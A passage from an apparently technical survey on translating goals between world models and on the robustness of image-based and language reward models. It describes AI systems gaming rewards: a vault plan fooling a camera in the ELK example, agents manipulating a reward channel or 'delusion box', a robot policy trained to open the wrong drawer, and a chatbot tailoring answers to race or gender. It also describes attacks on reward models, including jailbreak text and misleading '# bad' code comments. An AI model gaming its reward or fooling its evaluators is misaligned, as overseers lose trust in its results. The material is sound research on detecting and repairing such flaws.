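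These are the utilities that φ gives to the five new cells for de Blanc's goal and for two other goals the agent might have had:

| Goal in the old corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the distance to the right end | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The first row matches de Blanc's intuition, but it is also the easiest case, because one sensor reading identifies the right end in both models. An agent whose goal was to see the right end would not have needed a map. For the same reason, the other local optima probably also kept the goal at the right end, though de Blanc reports only the best one.

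The last row is less satisfactory. A designer who knew about the fifth cell would have written −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Both versions send the agent to the right end, but the translated one makes the two steps next to the middle cell worth half as much as the others. Scaling or shaping cannot remove that difference, so the two versions can rank unfinished policies differently.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous states, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. Even the best hill-climbing run stopped slightly short of the optimum. Its ψ sends old cell 2 to the left end with probability 0.014, and moving that probability to new cell 2 would lower the total error.

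### A diamond or a glass copy

Suppose a sealed box at the right end contains either a diamond or a glass copy, and pulling a lever swaps one for the other. No sensor can detect which one is inside. Each cell now has two states, one for each object the box could contain. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end while the box contains the diamond.

If we swap the words "diamond" and "glass" throughout the new model, every transition matrix and sensor matrix stays the same. A map that matches diamond with diamond therefore has the same error as one that matches diamond with glass. An agent that believes the box contains the diamond leaves the lever alone under the first map and pulls it under the second. De Blanc's criterion gives no way to choose between them, because he requires the map to ignore the names of the states.

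More information can break the tie. For example, the agent could match its current beliefs between the two models, which de Blanc's criterion doesn't do, or a scale could weigh the box. The method can locate a goal only if what the designer cares about affects the model's structure.

Another option is to define the goal entirely in terms of percepts, the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives in a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. A percept goal also can't distinguish the diamond from the copy, which is how it avoids the ambiguous translation.

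In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the designer writes a description of the goal, and the agent learns a model and then looks for the part of it that fits the description. Hibbard was responding to Ring and Orseau's argument that agents with goals defined on observations would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that changes what they observe.

Hibbard's first example has three on–off variables, and the agent normally observes two of them. The agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the third, which the designer describes only as the variable the agent doesn't observe. The agent can replace its observations with any values it likes, but it leaves them alone because false values would make its guesses worse. While it observes the real values, it can always work out the third variable, which copies the previous value of one it sees. After one step of false observations,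 its guess is right 99% of the time, and after enough steps, it is no better than chance.

This depends on the environment being partly random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. He demonstrates the approach with two examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

A description can also match no part of the learned model, or several parts. In the corridor, "the cell where a step right leaves you in place" matches one cell in each model. "The middle cell" matches none of the four old cells, and "a cell from which you see neither end" matches two old cells and three new ones. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and that designers will know enough to write good descriptions, so he leaves de Blanc's problem to the matching step.

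### When the old model is a person's

De Blanc's agent at least has its old model written down. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth considers an AI system that tries to serve a person's values. These values concern latent variables, things the person infers but doesn't directly observe. For example, the person may want somebody far away to be happy, not just to appear happy. But happiness is a variable in the person's own model, and the AI system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

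If the AI system plans with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it plans with its own, the variables the person cares about may be undefined. Watching the person's behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because people act on their estimates and make no choices that affect most of the strangers they care about. Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because some concepts, such as "tree", refer to patterns that help anyone predict the world, whatever model they use.

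*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a training problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. A plan that replaces the diamond with a copy could look perfect on camera. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), summarises the work in *ARC's first technical report* and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

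People can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters give the same answers on all of them. The direct translator applies a map like φ. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it to "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the video would fool a person.

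De Blanc's criterion can fail in the same way. Suppose the old model contains only "diamond present" and "diamond absent", and the new one adds "glass copy present". The camera shows a gem whether the diamond or the copy is present, so "glass copy present" best matches "diamond present" in the old model and gets the diamond's full utility.

Christiano and colleagues look for training penalties that would favour the translator, and try to find a counterexample to each:

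| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reporters | The simulator has to contain a whole human model | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex |
| Long computations | The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning | That reasoning may take less work than searching a huge predictor |
| Using the predictor's last results | The translator doesn't need the finished video | A reporter may find out what people will believe before it finds out what is true |
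| Working with many predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A reporter can give nonsense answers unless it recognises the expected predictor |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | A reporter can learn to look consistent |

They see more hope in penalising long computations than in penalising complexity, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. They count a single conceivable failure against a method, even if it is unlikely in practice. Extra labels of the same kind won't solve the problem. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that two situations can agree on every labelled easy case and differ on a hard one, so a method that must never wrongly approve a plan has to answer "no" to the hard case in both.

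In 2021, the three researchers hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress or understand clearly why the problem is hard. ARC has since turned to a more basic question. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says it now aims to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Such explanations might later help developers train a system on the causes of what its sensors show, but he says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. He gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

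### Concepts that any good model must contain

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when two models are guaranteed to share a concept. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so once its value is known, one part gives no further information about the other. They call this condition mediation.

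Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. She can be sure exactly when her variable also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that either part alone determines it. The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain any information that both parts contain. It is necessary because Bob could use either part as his variable, and Alice's would then have to be a function of that part.

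One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and distant chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's agent can therefore keep its temperature goal when it adopts quantum physics, if the new model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what connects them. The contents of the sealed box fail the redundancy condition because no sensor reading reveals them.

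The guarantee also holds approximately. In another example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, a model that records only the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

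Two models can represent the same concept on different scales. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that if the concepts vary enough between classes of observations, models that fit the same observations equally well have individual concepts that match except for their order and an invertible change of scale. In the heated room, this would identify a variable that tracks temperature, but not whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or even whether higher numbers mean warmer. Somebody would still have to find out where 20 °C lies on the learned scale before using the reward −|T − 20|.

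Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation*, an introduction by Abram Demski, compares concepts to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook whose tags match a visitor's questions. Putting material that several questions share into its own notebook helps keep the pile small. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same information have approximately equivalent notebooks.

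According to *Research directions in condensation*, the equivalence should be one-to-one if the concepts bear on clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, each concept in one system may correspond to a small group in the other, and a goal defined on one concept would have to refer to the whole group. The survey calls its worked example, which uses sums of dice rolls, somewhat artificial. It describes ordinary scenes as likely to be difficult because, for example, a tree and its branches affect overlapping parts of a picture.

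All these results compare models, but an AI system may not have an explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment's transitions, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model. The model must be accurate if the agent succeeds at long sequences of goals, but the guarantee is trivial if the agent can manage only one goal at a time. The extracted model could supply the matrices T₁ˣ in de Blanc's criterion, but not the map φ.

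Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, studies agents with limited memory and a fixed time horizon. He merges any two histories of observations that no such agent could tell apart, and proves that this gives a unique smallest model. If the agents can also keep track of time, every goal defined on their observations and actions keeps exactly the same value in the smaller model. For rewards on hidden states, he proves only a bound on the error, which can be too loose to be useful. In the standard Tiger problem, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. The reward therefore depends on where the tiger is, which the agent never observes directly, and Nixon calls his bound vacuous here. The exact guarantee thus covers the percept goals that de Blanc rejected, but not the goals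 about hidden states that de Blanc wanted agents to have.

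## An image-based reward checked against human labels

De Blanc's agent had to search for a map between its two models. A simulator that renders images already has a map from each state to its image, so we can compare a reward computed from camera images with one computed from joint positions, or with a person's judgement of the same scene. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

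### Scoring a picture against a sentence

Their reward comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a vector, and the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To make a simulated humanoid robot kneel, the researchers wrote the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward for each state is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector and the vector of the rendered image:

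R(s) = cos(CLIP(sentence), CLIP(ψ(s))),

where ψ is the renderer. This is a pulled-back reward with ψ as the encoding map.

An image's vector also reflects things unrelated to kneeling, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the researchers tried adding a second sentence for the neutral scene, "a humanoid robot", and shifting each image's vector towards the line through the two sentences' vectors.

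Even without this correction, agents succeeded at five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling and the splits, in all 100 test runs. A run counted as a success if a human rater judged the pose correct for at least half of it. "Hands on hips" succeeded in 64% of runs, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" never succeeded. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg may be impossible for a robot with round feet, in which case the reward didn't cause the failure.

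The way the simulator drew the scene had a large effect on the agent's success. With the simulator's standard colours and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The robot and the physics stayed the same, so only the encoding changed. As with the Fahrenheit thermometer, the old reward rule still ran on the new inputs but scored them differently.

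### What the distance to human labels measures

Nobody had a formula for kneeling, so one of the researchers labelled images by hand, giving 1 if both knees touched the floor and the robot was in balance, and 0 otherwise. The label and the CLIP reward both depend only on the state the robot reaches, so canonicalising just subtracts the mean. The EPIC distance then depends only on the correlation between score and label:

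ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean score of goal images − mean score of other images) / (standard deviation of all scores),

where p is the share of images that show the goal.

Rocamonde and colleagues tested four CLIP models of different sizes on a kneeling task. The distance between the rewards and the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Agents trained with the three smaller models never knelt, while those trained with the largest always did. Measuring the distance therefore revealed that the rewards were improving before any agent could do the task, but not how small the distance had to be for an agent to succeed.

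The correction with the second sentence also lowered the distance for every model size. It did not fix the three poses that had failed, and strong versions of it made them worse.

The formula helps explain why no fixed distance marks a reward as good enough. Suppose images that show the goal score 0.30 on average and other images score 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. If half the images show the goal, the distance is 0.33. If one in twenty does, the distance is 0.51, although the reward is the same.

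A yes-or-no label also puts graded rewards at a disadvantage. In the heated room, the reward −|T − 20| and a label that gives 1 at 20 °C and 0 elsewhere both make it optimal to go straight to 20 °C and stay there. Yet their EPIC distance is 0.48 when all eleven temperatures are equally common.

The labelled images came from successive stages of a training run with the largest model. They probably cover the poses that this agent tried, but agents trained with the smaller models may have settled into other poses. If a smaller model gave one of those a high score, the distance would miss it, as it missed the false goal in Mirage. The human labels and CLIP scores were also based on the same images, so neither could account for a knee hidden from the camera.

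### The same moment from another camera

Later image-based rewards depend on the picture in the same way. In a test in *MARVL* (2026), the camera switched at random every five steps along one fixed run. The raw reward fluctuated drastically, while a version with a fine-tuned image encoder stayed steady. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two views of the same run. The second view changed the paper's own reward, DiTaR, by 3.2%, and an earlier reward, ReWiND, by 18.5%.

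These percentages don't show how much harm a new view does. A camera that lowered every reward by 20% would change no decision. But a camera that raised the score of a single wrong state by a few points could change the best policy. The EPIC distance between the rewards from the two views would distinguish these cases. Switching cameras during a run is riskier, especially if the camera is on the robot's wrist, because the agent may then earn more reward by choosing a view that makes the state look better than it is.

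Combining camera views can make a reward model more accurate. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, gave a reward model several views at once, along with the camera positions. Its errors in estimating progress were 41–69% smaller than those from averaging separate single-view estimates. Combining views doesn't help if no camera shows what matters, and the reward model may give no warning. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that none signalled when the decisive view was missing.

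### The check, step by step

Take the task of opening the middle one of several drawers, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used to test image-based rewards. One reward reads the drawers' positions from the simulator, and the other reads camera images and the instruction. An engineer can compare them as follows:

1. Record the same transitions in both encodings, saving the simulator's state and the camera image at every step under a shared number.
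2. Score each transition with both rewards, giving each reward its own kind of input. The shared number does the work of the encoding map, so nobody has to translate either reward.
3. Canonicalise both rewards, using the same random draws of states and actions.
4. Compute the Pearson distance on one list of transitions, with the same weights for both rewards.
5. Add rare states and states chosen to fool the image-based reward, and compute the distance again.
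6. Train a policy on each reward and judge both policies by the drawers' positions.

Step 3 can require a simulator that renders situations nobody recorded, because EPIC's canonical form includes moves between random pairs of states. If a reward takes one image from before the move and one from after, the engineer can pair stored images from different runs. But Robometer, one of the reward models that Luo and colleagues tested, takes eight frames of a run, and no recording shows a robot jumping from the middle of one run to the middle of another. The engineer would have to set the simulator to the required states and render new frames. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed that some of the shaping remains if the missing pairs are left out.

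Rewards that depend on a single state avoid this problem, because canonicalising them only subtracts their mean, which the engineer can estimate from the stored images. If only the image-based reward has this form, the other reward still needs the full correction. This correction doesn't require images, because the other reward is a formula over drawer positions and can be computed for any pair of states.

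Step 5 needs new pictures for either kind of reward. A simulator can combine the arm's position from one run with the drawers' positions from another, but on a real robot somebody has to stage the scene. Liang and colleagues suggest looking for cases such as motion that has no effect, an object put in the wrong place, and a success that the robot later undoes. In their tests, most models' moment-by-moment scores for videos followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Recordings of successful runs can't expose this fault because progress and time rise together in them.

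### Ten pictures of three situations

Step 4 implicitly depends on the encoding. Suppose a move can end in three equally likely states, which earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 2 and 1 under another. Both have a mean of 1, and their deviations from it are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), so the correlation is 1/2 and the EPIC distance is 0.50.

Now eight cameras film the first state, while one camera films each of the others. An engineer who treats every camera's picture as a separate state has ten encoded states, and may sample them uniformly. Eight of the ten earn 0 under both rewards, so the correlation rises to 3.1/4.1 ≈ 0.76. Splitting the second state instead, where the rewards disagree, has the opposite effect:

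| State split into eight copies | Encoded states | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.50 |
| First | 10 | 0.35 |
| Second | 10 | 0.57 |

The rewards still disagree about which state is best, and nothing about the task has changed.

Fixing the distribution over the underlying situations before choosing an encoding solves this problem. Each situation keeps a weight of 1/3, so each of the eight copies gets 1/24, and the distance returns to 0.50. In practice, the engineer first draws a simulator state and then a camera and lighting for it. The random draws in step 3 should come from the same fixed distribution.

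The fixed distribution need not be uniform. A situation in which the robot spends most of its time may deserve a large weight, but it shouldn't get more weight just because there are more pictures of it. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes half of its 2,000 test observations from a random policy and half from a trained one. For a task about turning a cube, it renders 10,000 random rotations instead. The method for sampling rotations also needs to be specified, because drawing three rotation angles uniformly makes some orientations more common than others.

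*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) calculates an EPIC distance within each run and averages the results, which can also hide a reward's failure to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 in a successful run and from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2 in a failed one. A learned reward that gives 0, 0.5 and 1 in both runs has a distance of 0 in each, although it scores the failure as highly as the success. Pooling the two runs before calculating the distance gives 0.39.

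### Using the distance to choose or train a reward

Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used EPIC to match learned skills to tasks in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*. They first trained a robot arm without a task, which produced a family of skills and a network that scores how well each movement fits each skill. This network provides a reward function for every skill. Given a new task, a program searches, without moving the robot, for the skill whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance to the task's reward. On a pushing task, the chosen skill earned 80.2 on average before any further training, compared with 75.4 for the best method that tried out skills in the environment. The search requires a task reward that can be evaluated in any state, which an engineer with only human labels could not provide.

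Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, went further and trained an image-based reward to minimise its EPIC distance from labels that record which stage of a task the robot has reached, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door open. Agents performed worse when the reward was trained by ordinary regression on the labels instead. But a reward that matched the labels perfectly would be constant throughout each stage and give no guidance within it, so they added a term that favours later moments in expert demonstrations.

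On new recordings of furniture assembly, the image-based reward was at a distance of 0.07 from the stage labels, the kind of label it learned from, while the closest rival was at 0.60. On four simulated tasks, it was much farther from the hand-written rewards, at distances between 0.47 and 0.54. Even so, on one of those tasks, pushing an object, agents trained on the image-based reward did better than agents trained on the hand-written one.

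Training lowers the distance only on the transitions in the training data. Kim and colleagues first trained an agent on a reward learned from expert demonstrations, then added that agent's imperfect runs to the data. Adding these runs improved the final agents, as one would expect if the first reward had been unreliable outside expert behaviour.

### When a good score still leads to a bad policy

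There is evidence that more accurate image-based rewards produce better policies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs and the performance of agents trained on it. They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward, using models from 2025:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
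|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

On a benchmark scored from 1 to 5, the two models had average errors of 0.91 and 0.67. Their success differed greatly even though their errors differed by only about a quarter of a point, but each figure in the table is based on only 20 trials.

EPIC distances predict performance less well when the rewards are all fairly good. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods such as Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward as code and revises it after training. On ten simulated tasks, these rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from a reference reward, while random rewards were about 0.65 from it. Among the designed rewards, distance had almost no correlation with performance (−0.08). The transitions used to compute the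 distances came from a competent policy, so they leave out many of the mistakes a learning agent makes. The reference may also be one of many rewards that work, as in the heated room, where two rewards 0.48 apart lead to the same optimal behaviour.

Success rates can mislead too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measures progress faithfully. The drawer task shows how this can happen. Luo and colleagues trained a policy on Robometer's scores, and it opened the middle drawer more often. It also opened the wrong drawer more often. These are the changes in percentage points:

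| Reward used for training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and only the wrong one in 14.1%. Robometer gave the correct-drawer runs an average score of 0.64 and the wrong-drawer runs 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs. It looked accurate overall because most failed runs made little progress and scored low.

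When a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour, ideal training multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the run's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds that of the runs it can replace. Training therefore makes both outcomes more common, since their averages of 0.64 and 0.61 are well above 0.32.

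This suggests a quick test between steps 5 and 6. The engineer runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average score with that of the runs they can replace. The test was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

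The last row of the drawer table gives results for a repair that uses recombined states. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. Runs that opened only the wrong drawer now appear to have achieved nothing, and their average score falls to 0.19. On a real robot, policies trained in simulation with this repair opened only the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% without it. They opened the correct drawer about as often either way. The repair assumes that the instruction names every object that should stay moved. If the robot had to push a box aside to reach the drawer, the simulator would put the box back, which could hide the open drawer in the new images.

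## Language reward models given reworded inputs

A robot's reward can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues built RoboRMBench, a benchmark of 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions, to test image-based reward models. Paraphrasing the instruction could change a model's output for the same recording from failure to success.

A chatbot's behaviour is text too. A language reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several responses.

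### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

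Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt therefore changes nothing, and that amount can vary from prompt to prompt. For this reason, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x.

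Equivalent rewards also lead to the same chatbot. Under the e^(r/β) rule from the drawer task, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes that factor.

This is potential shaping in a one-step task, where the prompt x is the state, the response is the action, and shaping can only add −Φ(x). *From r to Q\** (2024) instead treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. Shaping can then move reward between tokens, but it still changes a response's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

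### A harmless shift and a harmful one

Two wordings of the same answer are two encodings of one outcome. Take the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean". A response that names two animals is better than one that names three, because it follows the instruction. Suppose somebody rewords the prompt as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and two reward models that agreed on the original now give different scores:

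| Prompt | Score for two animals | Score for three animals | Predicted chance that a person prefers two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Reworded, model 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 69% |
| Reworded, model 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 33% |

Model 1 lowers both scores by one point, which doesn't change their order. Model 2 reverses the order, so a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to ignore the number in the reworded instruction.

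Sensitivity to the wording of responses is riskier, because a chatbot can choose that wording. Suppose a reward model gives a right answer 1.2 and a wrong answer 0.4 in plain text, and adds one point for a bulleted list. It ranks the two answers correctly when both have the same format, but the wrong answer as a list scores 1.4 and outscores the right answer in plain text.

RM-Bench, a benchmark that many later papers use, tests whether style sways a reward model's judgment. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it includes each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and pairs every style of the better response with every style of the worse one. A fixed bonus for elaborate style lowers accuracy in the "hard" pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, but has no effect when the styles match. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward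 models do little better than guessing on the hard pairs.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of shift in one widely used reward model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, kept those where the difference shouldn't matter, and scored identical responses under both versions. Scores were about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. GRPO, a common training method, compares only responses to the same prompt, so this constant shift doesn't affect it. But responses also scored higher under the prompt the chatbot had written them for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus varies among responses to the same prompt, so it rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to race or gender.

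Even a constant shift matters if a program compares scores across prompts or checks them against a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether a robot has succeeded. An engineer who uses two wordings to repeat the step-by-step check for image-based rewards should therefore subtract each prompt's mean score, not the overall mean.

### Twenty-eight transformations

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. They used 28 transformations that should preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking:

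| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Adding quotation marks or a random web link; writing the prompt in a simple cipher |
| Naturalistic | 10 | Paraphrasing; translating into Spanish and back; typing errors |
| Targeted at one subject | 9 | Renaming variables in code; swapping the answer formats in maths; adding a "jailbreak" text that urges the chatbot to ignore its rules |

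They tested ten of the leading public reward models of December 2024. Seven output a score, and three are language models that read both responses and choose one. These are results for three of the ten, as the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after each change:

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
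| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| One jailbreak text | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |
| "# bad" after each line of the right code, "# good" after each line of the wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

(8B means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.)

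With the misleading code comments, eight of the ten models did worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. When Wu and colleagues instead put "# bad" after every line of both programs, the three models in the table lost at most two points. As with the bulleted list, ranking accuracy falls most when the change favours one response over the other.

The misleading comments are closer to an attack than to a rewording, but the smallest of the three models also lost 16 points under ordinary paraphrasing. The larger models did worse too. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original ranking is a poor guide to which model will perform best on unfamiliar wording.

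Wu and colleagues also found large changes in the raw scores even when the ranking of responses stayed the same, and they warn that these changes could make training unstable. Some of the changes may be harmless because they shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

### Training for equal scores

Their repair is to train the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ, training minimises

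(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores for the two wordings. The weight α is 10 in the main experiments. Both scores use the same prompt, so the penalty targets the kind of shift a chatbot can exploit. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which worked less well.

These are the percentages of correct rankings on the four parts of RewardBench, averaged over the transformations that apply to each:

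| Part | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Equal scores, original | Equal scores, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which contains trickier conversations, the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from the new model doing worse on the original questions, by 4.2 points, and the rest came from it doing 3.6 points better on the transformed ones. On Safety it did worse on both, even though its drop was smaller. A model that gave every response the same score would have no drop, so accuracy on the transformed questions is the better measure. By that measure, the repair helped on three of the four parts.

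The repair also helped with changes that the model had not seen in training. On Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrasing itself barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings helped less, leaving a drop of 12.9 points.

### Ties on unrelated questions

A paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and training the reward model to score both versions equally then teaches it to ignore a real difference. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a method called Crome. In Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model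 learns to prefer the better version.

To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use now, so a difference in length or polish shouldn't earn either of them a higher score. Training treats the pair as a tie and minimises

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the Bradley–Terry probability. This is smallest when d is zero. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

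The reWordBench data were not yet public, so Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed 23 of the transformations. Their best Crome model was the most accurate on 21 of them, with an average gain of up to 9.1%. It lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the questions were transformed, compared with 21.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial training examples. These losses are close, so most of Crome's lead over RRM on reworded inputs seems to come from its higher accuracy on the original questions.

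Crome did best on the original RewardBench with ties made with unrelated questions. On reWordBench, it did better with ties in which a language model rewrites the losing answer to have the winning answer's content but keep its own style. This second method depends on the language model rewriting accurately, which the unrelated questions don't require.

Newer methods also differ in whether developers have to name the irrelevant features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a trained reward model for five named style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) doesn't require such a list, which helps when developers don't know which features the reward model has picked up.

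### Who decides which rewordings are neutral

The main objection to this work is that wording can be part of what people value. A clear explanation is better than a muddled one with the same facts, and tone is most of what matters in a letter of condolence. Treating two wordings as equivalent merges them into one state. If users care about the difference, the reward fails to capture part of the goal, as the corridor reward did when the sensor merged cells 2 and 3.

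Wu and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem, since putting quotation marks around a response arguably worsens its style and could justify a lower score. They therefore apply such changes to both responses and check only the ranking. This comparison works if the change harms both responses equally.

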